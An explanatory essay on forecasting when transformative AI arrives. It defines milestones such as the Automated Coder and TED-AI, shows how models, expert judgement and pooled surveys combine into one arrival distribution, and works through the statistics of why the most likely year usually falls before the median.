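# Combining Models and Expert Judgement into One Forecast of When Transformative AI Arrives, and Why Its Median and Mode Differ

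## What a forecast of AI arrival consists of

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers have tried for decades to predict when it, or something close to it, will arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and gave a median arrival date of 2050. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes its own forecasts and the models behind them, cites both forecasts in a short history of the field in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

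People in the field call such forecasts "timelines", and the public usually hears a timeline as a single year. That year summarizes a fuller forecast, which should include a definition of what is arriving, a probability for each date, and a procedure for getting from the evidence to those probabilities. In practice, the procedure combines calculation and opinion.

### An invented forecast

An arrival distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to each possible date for a stated milestone, and to the possibility that the milestone never arrives. The example below uses invented numbers that make the arithmetic easy.

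| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 15% | 23% |
| 2029 | 12% | 35% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 | 9% | 54% |
| 2032 | 8% | 62% |
| 2033 | 7% | 69% |
| 2034 | 6% | 75% |
| 2035 | 5% | 80% |
| 2036 | 4% | 84% |
| 2037 | 4% | 88% |
| 2038 | 3% | 91% |
| 2039 | 2% | 93% |
| 2040 | 2% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | |

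The right-hand column is the cumulative probability, a running total of the yearly chances. The median is the date when this total reaches 50%. The total is 45% at the end of 2030 and 54% a year later, so the median falls in 2031 (in July, if the forecaster spreads each year's probability evenly over its months). Similarly, the 10th percentile is the date when the total reaches 10%, early in 2028, and the 90th percentile is in the late summer of 2038. This forecaster therefore sees an 80% chance that the milestone arrives in the ten and a half years between those dates.

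The mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year for arrival. Here it is 2028, which has a 15% probability. The median is three years later because, unlike the mode, it depends on the total probability of all later dates.

The mean is the average date, with each date weighted by its probability. "Never" has no date, so strictly speaking this forecast has no mean. If the 5% on "never" is left out, the mean is the very start of 2032. The mean is sensitive to distant dates. If the forecaster moved the 2% on 2040 to 2140, the mean would move about two years later, while the median, the mode and both percentiles would not change.

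The probability given to "never" can affect the median as well. A forecaster who gives it more than 50% has no median, and one who gives it more than 10% has no 90th percentile. Some forecasters avoid the problem by reporting a median that assumes the milestone will arrive. In the invented table, this only moves the median from July 2031 to April 2031, but when a forecaster seriously doubts the milestone will arrive, the difference can be years.

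### Arrival of what?

These numbers can't be interpreted until the forecaster names the milestone. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people date when they talk about timelines. The first is an AI system having a particular capability. Later ones include effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and finally everyone being dead. Even milestones that sound alike can get very different dates. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for unaided machines beating people at every task, and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation. It is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer than the first.

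Transformative AI is awkward to forecast because it is defined by its consequences, so no one could be sure it had arrived until those consequences had occurred. Forecasters often substitute a narrower milestone defined as a capability. Four such milestones, all from the AI Futures Project, come up often and are ordered here roughly from easiest to hardest.

The easiest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman coder (SC) also only writes code, but it must be far more capable. An SC must be as productive as the company would be if all its coders were as good as its best one, each worked 30 times as fast, and there were 30 copies of each. The SC was the main milestone in the timelines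 forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research. Besides coding ability, a SAR needs what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, again use a company's preference as the test, putting SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather have the AIs and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AIs.

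Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work, not just the work done at an AI company. In the 2025 model, this means it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Of the four, TED-AI is the nearest to transformative AI, but its definition covers only what a system can do, while the Industrial Revolution comparison concerns what happens once people use it.

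A term's definition can also change while its name stays the same. In the AI Futures Project's earlier work, a SAR had to match the best researchers while also being 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The group dropped the multipliers in December 2025, so forecasts of SAR arrival made before then refer to a harder target than later ones.

### Models, judgement and delays

A combined forecast has three ingredients. The first is an explicit model, a set of rules that turns stated inputs into a date. One of the simplest extends the trend in frontier AI companies' revenue until that revenue makes up most of the world economy. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project started from revenue of about $20 billion a year, multiplying by 4.1 each year, and projected that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but admits there is something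 silly about it, because every previous fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off.

That calculation uses one growth rate, and nobody knows the right one. If revenue grew by half that factor, about 2 times a year, the arrival date would be late 2037. At twice the factor, it would be the start of 2030. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing each uncertain input at random from the range the forecaster finds plausible, calculating the arrival date, and repeating the process many times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by each year gives an arrival distribution, which is the model output.

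A quicker method is to run the model once with every input set to its median. The date from this median-parameter run can differ from the median of the simulations. Suppose a milestone requires two separate advances, and the forecaster gives each an independent 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030. The median-parameter run gives 2030, but both advances happen by then in only a quarter of the simulations, so the median of the simulations is later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two dates separately for this reason, and notes that the gap is sometimes significant.

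The second ingredient is expert judgement, which may come from a survey or from the forecaster. The group's 2025 model already includes judgement, since only some of its inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The reason to build the model anyway is that it makes those guesses explicit, so other people can change them and see how that affects the forecast. The group's best guess is that extrapolating trends also has a better track record than intuition alone.

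Finally, the forecaster uses judgement again to decide how far to believe the model's output. The result is the all-things-considered forecast. In April 2025 the two versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model gave Eli Lifland, one of their creators, SC medians of 2027 and 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland put some weight on the possibility that the model might rest on confused thinking or leave something out, and some on other methods, which mostly gave later dates.

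What Lifland describes in words is close to a mixture, a distribution that someone makes by averaging several distributions with weights. For two sources, the chance of arrival by a given date is

P(by date) = w × P₁(by date) + (1 − w) × P₂(by date),

where w is the weight on the first source. Take the invented table as the model output and give it a weight of 70%. The other 30% goes to the view that the model is badly wrong and that nothing will arrive before 2041. By the end of 2033 the mixture has reached 0.7 × 69%, or 48.3%, and a year later it has reached 52.5%. The median has moved from 2031 to 2034. What gets averaged is the probability of each date, which is a different operation from averaging the two medians, and the weights themselves are one more judgement.

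The third ingredient is structural delay, which is time added by something other than missing capability. Causes include shortages of chips or electricity, regulation, slow adoption and a deliberate decision to slow down. A model can already include some of these delays. In the group's 2025 model, for example, the growth of computing power and staff slows as companies run into limits on chips, investment, energy and recruiting. A forecaster who adds a year to that model's result for chip shortages may be counting the same delay twice.

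The forecaster explicitly assumes that other delays won't happen, which makes the forecast conditional. Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 dates, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, added a forecasting panel's views on such a slowdown to the group's timelines and found that the TED-AI median moved 7 to 9 months later. That estimate treats a slowdown as equally likely whether TED-AI is close or far away, which seems doubtful.

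### The medians on offer in late 2026

Most people who ask about timelines want a date they can plan around and compare with last year's, rather than a table of probabilities. A median seems to meet that need, but the several medians in use are decades apart.

The earliest forecast comes from Lifland and colleagues, who judged in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. Their individual probabilities that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so their medians fall on both sides of the start of 2028.

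By July 2026, the median on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was 8 November 2030, a figure that predates the November revisions. Ånestrand (2025) explains in *Forecasting AGI* that such a system must pass a hard Turing test, show skill at robotics, and do well on benchmarks of general knowledge and programming. The median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027. These forecasts change quickly. In February 2026, the Metaculus date for the general system was April 2033.

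*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for "full automation".

The latest date is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a panel's answers from April and May. The milestone was a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

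The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that transformative AI arrives, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Including that chance moves the median to the date when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between the two puts the overall median around 2057, about seven years later. This estimate is rough because it treats the panel's median answers as if they came from one person.

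The distance between two medians can also exaggerate a disagreement. Erdil's 2040 looks very far from the AI Futures Project's 2027. In November 2026, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, and Patel reports that they agreed this was not a huge difference in probability. Mowshowitz is even closer to the project, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50% but "not so far under".

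## Why the most likely year usually comes before the median

In the invented forecast above, the most likely year came three years before the median. Real forecasts look similar. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a spring 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI at the time. The mode was 2028, though Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, the 10th percentile was 2027, and the 90th was after 2050. Ord also looks at forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had the same shape, stretched by different amounts.

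TED-AI can't arrive before today, so if a forecaster's median is four years away, it can arrive at most four years earlier than the median but decades later. Half of the probability has to fit into those four years, which gives each of them a large share, while the other half is spread over all later years and no single year gets much of it.

### The log-normal case

The log-normal distribution makes this exact. A wait is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, with centre μ and standard deviation σ. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the wait is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. If the median is 5 years, arrival more than 2.5 years before the median is as likely as arrival more than 5 years after it.

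The probability density at time t, meaning the probability per year around that time, is

f(t) = 1 / (tσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln t − μ)² / (2σ²)).

Half of the bell curve lies below μ, so the median wait is exp(μ). The mode is where f(t) peaks. Taking the logarithm of f(t) and keeping only the terms that contain t leaves

−ln t − (ln t − μ)² / (2σ²).

The slope of the log density with respect to ln t is −1 − (ln t − μ)/σ², which is zero when ln t = μ − σ². The mode is therefore exp(μ − σ²), or the median multiplied by exp(−σ²). The mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), so it comes after the median.

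The −1 in the slope makes the mode earlier than the median. It comes from the 1/t in the density, which converts probability per unit of log time into probability per year. With a median of 5 years and σ = 1, there is a 25.6% chance of arrival between 2.5 and 5 years from now, and the same chance between 5 and 10 years. But the earlier period is half as long, so the chance averages about 10% per year in that period and about 5% per year in the later one.

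The size of the gap depends on σ. All the forecasts below have a median of 5 years.

| σ | Mode (years) | Chance of arrival by the mode | Mean (years) | 10th percentile (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.7 | 40% | 5.2 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 31% | 5.7 | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 16% | 8.2 | 1.4 | 18.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 7% | 15.4 | 0.7 | 34.2 |

If a forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, the mode moves earlier. In the bottom row, the most likely time is six months from now because the forecaster has very little idea when the milestone will arrive, not because they expect it soon. They give it only a 7% chance of arriving by then.

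Real forecasts can have even longer tails than the log-normal. In a log-normal, the 10th percentile multiplied by the 90th equals the square of the median. Ord puts Kokotajlo's 10th percentile at about 1 year away, the median at 4 years and the 90th percentile at 25 or more. A log-normal with the same 10th percentile and median would have its 90th percentile at 16 years. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038, about 12 years away, and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. A log-normal with that median and a 10th percentile of 3 years would have its 90th percentile at 48 years.

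### A constant yearly chance

Some forecasters estimate, for each year, how likely the milestone is to arrive if it hasn't already. Suppose the answer is always 12.9%, which also gives a median of 5 years. The chance of arrival in the first year is then 12.9%. The milestone can arrive in the second year only if it didn't arrive in the first, so that chance is 11.3%, and the third year's is 9.8%. The first year is therefore the most likely. If the milestone doesn't arrive that year, the forecast moves forward by a year, so the current year is again the most likely and the median is still 5 years away.

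So someone can say every year that the current year is the most likely one for arrival without contradicting themselves. With these numbers, there is a 25% chance that they will have to say it ten years in a row.

The mode can come later than this year only if the yearly chance of arrival, assuming the milestone hasn't arrived yet, rises at first by enough to make up for the possibility that it already has. If this year's chance is 15%, next year's has to be above 17.6% for next year to be the more likely date. In the previous section's table, 2028 had a 15% chance and 2031 only 9%, but the forecaster considers the two years about equally promising. There is a 55% chance that the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, and 9% out of that 55% is a chance of 16.4%. The same calculation for 2028 gives 16.3%. The figure in the table is lower for 2031 only because the milestone may have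 arrived by then.

### Where the long tail comes from

One source of the tail is multiplication. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend multiplies the remaining distance by the time each step takes, and is unsure of both. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a calculation of this kind for the Automated Coder (AC). It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

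wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1x. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. AC arrives about 11 months sooner if the true doubling time is half as long, but 21 months later if it is twice as long. Errors of that size are quite possible, since staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic, taken at face value, imply a doubling time of only about 2 months.

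Today's uplift is just as uncertain. Responses to Anthropic's April 2026 survey averaged 4x, while Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04x, from a study by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. With the same 5-month doubling time, an uplift of 4x today brings AC forward by 8 months, and 1.04x pushes it back by 23 months. Mowshowitz writes that small changes in the acceleration of an exponential can become "dramatic differences" in the date.

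Another reason to expect a roughly log-normal distribution here is that multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms, and the sum of many independent uncertain numbers tends towards a bell curve. The match can be poor when there are only two or three factors, or when one dominates the rest.

Trends can also slow down. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* measured the tasks that AI models can complete by how long each task takes a person. The length of those tasks was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Suppose a milestone requires tasks 1,000 times longer than today's. It is 3 years away at the fast rate and 6.3 years away at the slow rate. If the fast rate lasts one more year and the slow rate follows, the wait is 5.2 years.

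So far, the evidence from inside Anthropic goes against the predicted slowdown. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. That is a reason to put less weight on a stall, but the asymmetry remains, because a faster trend can bring arrival forward by at most the 3 years that are left, while a stall can delay it by any number of years.

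The longest waits come from worlds in which current methods aren't enough. Patel records Erdil saying, roughly, that he doubts Kokotajlo's expectation that AIs will improve AI research so much that progress soon runs away, even with a fixed amount of computing power. Without such a feedback loop, progress has to wait for more computing power, more data or a new idea, and no one can predict when a new idea will come by extrapolating a trend. If the idea has a 3% chance of coming in any given year, the median wait is 23 years.

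### The chance of "never"

If we add a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives to the 5-year log-normal forecast with σ = 1, every year's probability shrinks by a fifth. The mode stays at 1.8 years because the curve still peaks there. The median moves to 6.9 years because the original forecast now has to reach 62.5% for the new one to reach 50%, as with the expert panel in the previous section.

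If the chance of "never" is n, the overall median is the date when the forecast that assumes arrival reaches a cumulative probability of 0.5/(1 − n). A 10% chance of "never" moves the median from 5 years to 5.7, and a 40% chance moves it to 13.2. Changing n doesn't move the mode, but the median grows without limit as n approaches 50%.

The flatter the cumulative probability curve is near the median, the more a given chance of "never" delays the median. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* runs a model by the research group Epoch AI with several sets of inputs. With Epoch's own inputs, the median for transformative AI was 2036, and the probability was 70% by 2050 but only 80% by 2100. With inputs from superforecasters, the median was 2065 and the probability was 53% by 2070.

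If someone adds a 5% chance of a permanent barrier that the model leaves out, the model's own probability has to reach 52.6% before the overall figure reaches 50%. This delays the median by less than two years with Epoch's inputs, but by about four with the superforecasters' inputs, because by 2065 their curve is rising by barely half a percentage point a year.

### Two worlds

Forecasters often have two different futures in mind. In a near world, current methods are enough to build transformative AI, and the wait for it is log-normal with a median of 2 years and σ = 0.5. In a far world, they aren't enough, and the wait is log-normal with a median of 25 years and σ = 0.8. The overall forecast is a mixture of the two distributions, weighted by the forecaster's probability of each world.

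| Weight on the near world | Overall median (years) | Mode (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 19.4 | 1.6 |

Cutting the near world's weight from 60% to 40% moves the median more than eight years later, though the forecaster has changed only one belief, and only moderately. The chance of arrival within three years falls from 48% to 32%, which is enough to matter for planning. The median moves so far because there is little probability between the two worlds' likely arrival dates. With the near world at 40%, the cumulative probability is 40% after five years and takes another six and a half years to reach 50%.

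The mode doesn't move, because the near world's peak is so narrow that it stays the highest point until the weight on that world falls to about 6%. Below that, the mode jumps to 13 years. This stability doesn't count in the mode's favour, since a forecaster who gives the near world a weight of only 7% still has a mode of 1.6 years, with a median of 23 years.

Erdil's forecast seems to put the most likely year before the median. It gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, or roughly 10 percentage points a year. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If the two milestones were the same, only 30 points would be left for 2029 to 2040, or less than 3 a year, and the most likely year would be 2027 or 2028, more than a decade before the median. This is a rough reading because the milestones aren't quite the same, but it explains how Erdil and Kokotajlo can have medians so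 far apart while agreeing that their difference in probability isn't huge.

### Medians don't add

Many forecasts have stages, such as the time until AI can automate coding and the time from then to TED-AI. Adding up the median estimates for each stage usually gives a date that is too early.

If two independent stages run one after the other, each with a constant chance of finishing at any moment and an average length of 1 year, then each has a median of 0.69 years and the two medians add up to 1.39. The true median for both stages together is 1.68 years, and the chance of finishing both within 1.39 years is 40%. With ten such stages, the medians add up to 6.9 years but the true median is 9.7, and the chance of finishing within 6.9 years is 16%. Adding the medians gives too short a time because a stage can finish at most 0.69 years before its median but can overrun it by much more, and over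 ten stages a few large overruns are likely.

Adding up the most likely lengths is even worse. Each stage's mode is zero, so the sum is zero however many stages there are. For two stages, the true mode of their total length is 1 year.

Similarly, a scenario written by always choosing the most likely next event can leave out events that will probably happen at some point. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Eli Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extreme happens. A story built month by month would never include such an event, because in any one month it probably won't happen, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. Lifland says the team behind *AI 2027*, which is set close to its authors' modal year, tried to avoid this and probably should have included more surprises.

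Means do add, whether or not the stages are independent, and other fields use this to get around the problem. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, notes that many companies use the median as their best estimate. It advises replacing each median with an approximate mean, (3 × median + 10th percentile + 90th percentile)/5, before combining forecasts. For a log-normal with a median of 5 years and σ = 0.5, this formula gives 5.4 years, close to the true mean of 5.7. With σ = 1, it gives 6.9 years, well below the true mean of 8.2, and AI forecasts are often at least that skewed. A forecast with some probability on "never" has no finite mean, so the practical approach for AI timelines is to simulate all the stages together.

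Medians do add if a single unknown drives every stage, so that each stage's length always falls at the same percentile of its own distribution. AI forecasts probably fall between that case and full independence, since the supply of computing power affects both the automation of coding and whatever follows it. The AI Futures Project records that in April 2025 Lifland got a TED-AI median by adding one year to the median for the superhuman coder. That is a reasonable shortcut if one year was the average length of the extra stage. If it was the median of a skewed stage that doesn't depend on the earlier one, the result is a bit too early.

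### One run or many simulations

The same arithmetic explains why a run with every parameter set to its median can miss the median of the simulations. Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is equally likely to double every 3, 5 or 10 months and, independently, that the remaining distance is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 9 doublings. Those distances are roughly what a current uplift of 4x, 2x or 1.04x would imply. Multiplying each doubling time by each number of doublings gives nine equally likely waits, in months.

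| | 3 doublings | 4 doublings | 9 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months each | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| 5 months each | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| 10 months each | 30 | 40 | 90 |

The median-parameter run uses the middle value of each input, 5 months and 4 doublings, and gives 20 months. But the median of the nine results is 27 months, because five are longer than 20 months and only three are shorter.

The two figures agree if only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction. They also agree if the wait is a product of independent log-normal inputs, because the inputs' logarithms then have symmetrical distributions, so their medians add.

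The gap is larger if the milestone has several requirements, like the two independent advances in the previous section, which had only a 25% chance of both happening by their median date. Suppose the wait for each advance is log-normal, with a median of 5 years and σ = 1. A run with every parameter at its median gives 5 years. The median of the simulations is 8.6 years, because by then each advance has a 71% chance of having happened, and the chance that both have happened is about 50% (0.71 × 0.71).

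The error can also go the other way. If either advance is enough by itself, the run with median parameters still gives 5 years, but the median of the simulations is 2.9 years. A single run therefore tends to give too early a date when the model has many bottlenecks and too late a date when it has many alternative routes.

The gap can also be small. In one of the calculations they published in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent trend in AI models' research taste. They get a date of July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on whether they account for uncertainty in the inputs.

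### Limits of the rule

The mode depends on how the forecaster divides up time. Ord splits Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The most likely single year, 2028, is in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, which had the advantage of lasting four years when less than three years of the current term remained. The mode can also depend on very small differences in probability. In the log-normal forecast with a median of 5 years and σ = 1, the second year from now has a 12.6% chance and the third has 12.5%, a smaller difference than anyone's judgement can distinguish.

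The peak also depends on the scale. If the forecaster plots the same log-normal forecast against the logarithm of the wait, so that each doubling takes up equal space, the peak moves from 1.8 years to 5, while the median stays at 5.

A narrow spike in probability can put the mode almost anywhere, so a long right tail doesn't guarantee the textbook order of mode, then median, then mean (von Hippel, 2005). Suppose the forecaster moves 10% of the probability in the 5-year forecast to the tenth year, perhaps because a giant data centre is due to open then. The tenth year becomes the most likely, at 13%, while the median only moves from 5 years to 5.7.

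The textbook order holds for the log-normal distribution and, as von Hippel notes, for the gamma family, which includes waiting times under a constant yearly chance and sums of identical stages like those above. It can fail for numbers that come in whole units, as years do in many forecasts. In von Hippel's example, the number of adults in American households, the tail is on the right but the mean is below both the median and the mode. Smooth curves break the rule less often, and most ordinary violations are small, but *The Mean-Median-Mode Inequality* (Abadir, 2005) gives counterexamples with a single peak and positive skew. The median and mode can also coincide despite a long tail, as in the log-Laplace distribution, which replaces the log-normal's bell curve with a sharply pointed one, provided its tails aren't too heavy.

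A forecaster could also have good reasons for putting the mode after the median. The most common age at death, for example, is later than the median because the yearly chance of dying climbs steeply with age. For AI, suppose a forecaster expects a trend to reach its target in about five years and thinks it is more likely to get there early than late. The probabilities for the next five years might be 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, with the remaining 25% spread thinly over the following decades. This forecast has a long right tail, but its median is the end of the fourth year and its mode is the fifth.

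## Surveys of researchers and forecasters: many answers, one curve

A survey collects hundreds of individual forecasts, and someone has to combine them into a single curve before anyone can quote a median. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The medians of 2047 and 2116 mentioned earlier come from the 2023 survey.

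*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers replied to the survey's first wave, 21% of those contacted. All had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the organizers wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends this 15% response rate as normal for such a large survey, and explains that the invitation kept the topic vague so that people worried about AI risk wouldn't be more likely to answer. Some bias remains, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected machines to outperform humans 11 years sooner than everyone else did. A perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date, but the organizers' choices about wording and processing affect the date far more.

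### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives only three points on their cumulative probability curve. The organizers randomly assign each person one of two versions of the questions. In the fixed-probabilities version, people say how many years it will take until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that it will happen within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years.

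Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's three points. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the raw data to list the median answer to each question. For machines outperforming humans at every task, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities. A gamma curve through the first two reaches 90% at about 53 years, which is close enough to 50. The mismatch is larger for all occupations becoming automatable, where the median answers were 40, 70 and 100 years and a gamma curve through the first two reaches 90% at 112 years.

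Some individual fits were much worse. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The fitting procedure treated this as an error of ten percentage points, no worse than turning 50% into 60%, even though it replaces odds of 9 to 1 with odds of thousands to 1. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

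Adamczewski tried a scoring rule that penalizes such errors more heavily, then several other families of curve, including flexible ones that pass through all three points. None of this changed the combined result much. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why, but suspects it is because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Pooling the curves

Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's probabilities for each date. This is the mixture from the first section, with every respondent weighted equally. The obvious alternative is to take the median probability for each date. An invented survey of three people shows the difference.

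| Chance of arrival by | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 5% | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| 2040 | 90% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| 2050 | 95% | 60% | 5% | 53% | 60% |
| 2070 | 99% | 90% | 10% | 66% | 90% |
| 2100 | 100% | 98% | 20% | 73% | 98% |

Both pooled curves reach 50% around 2047, but they express very different levels of confidence. The median curve is the same as Ben's, which rises from 20% in 2036 to 80% in 2063. The mean curve passes 20% before 2030 because of Ana's forecast, and is still below 80% in 2100 because of Chloe's. The mean curve is the appropriate forecast for someone who thinks one of the three is right but has no idea which.

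Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities doesn't work. On average, respondents put a 50% chance of full automation of occupations 784,000 years away, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The median of the dates is usable, and it gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities.

Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of people's odds and converts the result back to a probability. This method gives extreme opinions much more weight than an ordinary average does. For answers of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the 1% drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The method doesn't work for this survey, because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer fixes the pooled result whatever everyone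 else thinks.

Here are the published method's results for 2023 alongside Adamczewski's preferred version, which merges the two questions, uses flexible curves and takes medians.

| Pooled curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

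(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for the occupations median, where Grace and colleagues have 2116.)

In the top row, the probability takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. This is the long right tail described in the previous section, which puts the most likely year well before the median. In the bottom row, the same rises take 25 and 30 years, so any gap between mode and median is likely to be much smaller. Part of that change comes from merging the questions, but Adamczewski also compared the two pooling methods on six milestones separately, and the median always gave the more concentrated curve. So some of the tail in the published curve reflects disagreement between respondents, and would be there even if each were quite sure of their own date.

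Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, with "very low" confidence that it is a better choice here than the mean. The mean seems preferable if the aim is to plan for what might happen, since it keeps the minority views.

Respondents' disagreement is easy to miss once their answers are combined into one curve. Adamczewski reports that the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. On the occupations question, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so a pooled figure of around 50% matches almost nobody's answer in either cluster.

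### The wording of the question

Respondents are randomly assigned a version of the question, so the effect of the wording can be measured, and it is large. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, people who answered with years put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while people who answered with probabilities put it 34 years away. The organizers don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The published date of 2047 lies between the 2040 from one half of the respondents and the 2057 from the other.

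The answers show the same thing before any curves are fitted to them. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years. Among people asked for the probability within a given number of years, the median was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years.

Nobody has established the cause. The years in the question may act as a hint, since someone who reads "10, 20 and 40 years" may assume that reasonable answers are spread over that range. The other version makes people name a date by which the milestone is 90% likely, which is awkward for anyone who thinks it may never happen. Some of them may have given enormous numbers to express that doubt.

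The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. The two medians were 69 years apart in 2023 and more than 60 years apart in both earlier waves, so the gap isn't due to one unusual sample. Yet an occupation is made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation, and respondents to both questions were told to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap.

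In 2047 the tasks curve is at 50% and the occupations curve is still below 20%. Only the tasks question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents to the occupations question might have allowed for wars or collapses. But for disruption alone to explain the gap, they would have to expect it to prevent arrival in more than 60% of the futures in which the milestone would otherwise have come by 2047, and few people are that pessimistic.

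Respondents might also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations, and desk work when they thought about tasks. The survey asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and their answers are some evidence against this explanation. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare, management and the arts made up the rest of the top five. If respondents saw physical work as the obstacle, plumbers and electricians should have come up more often.

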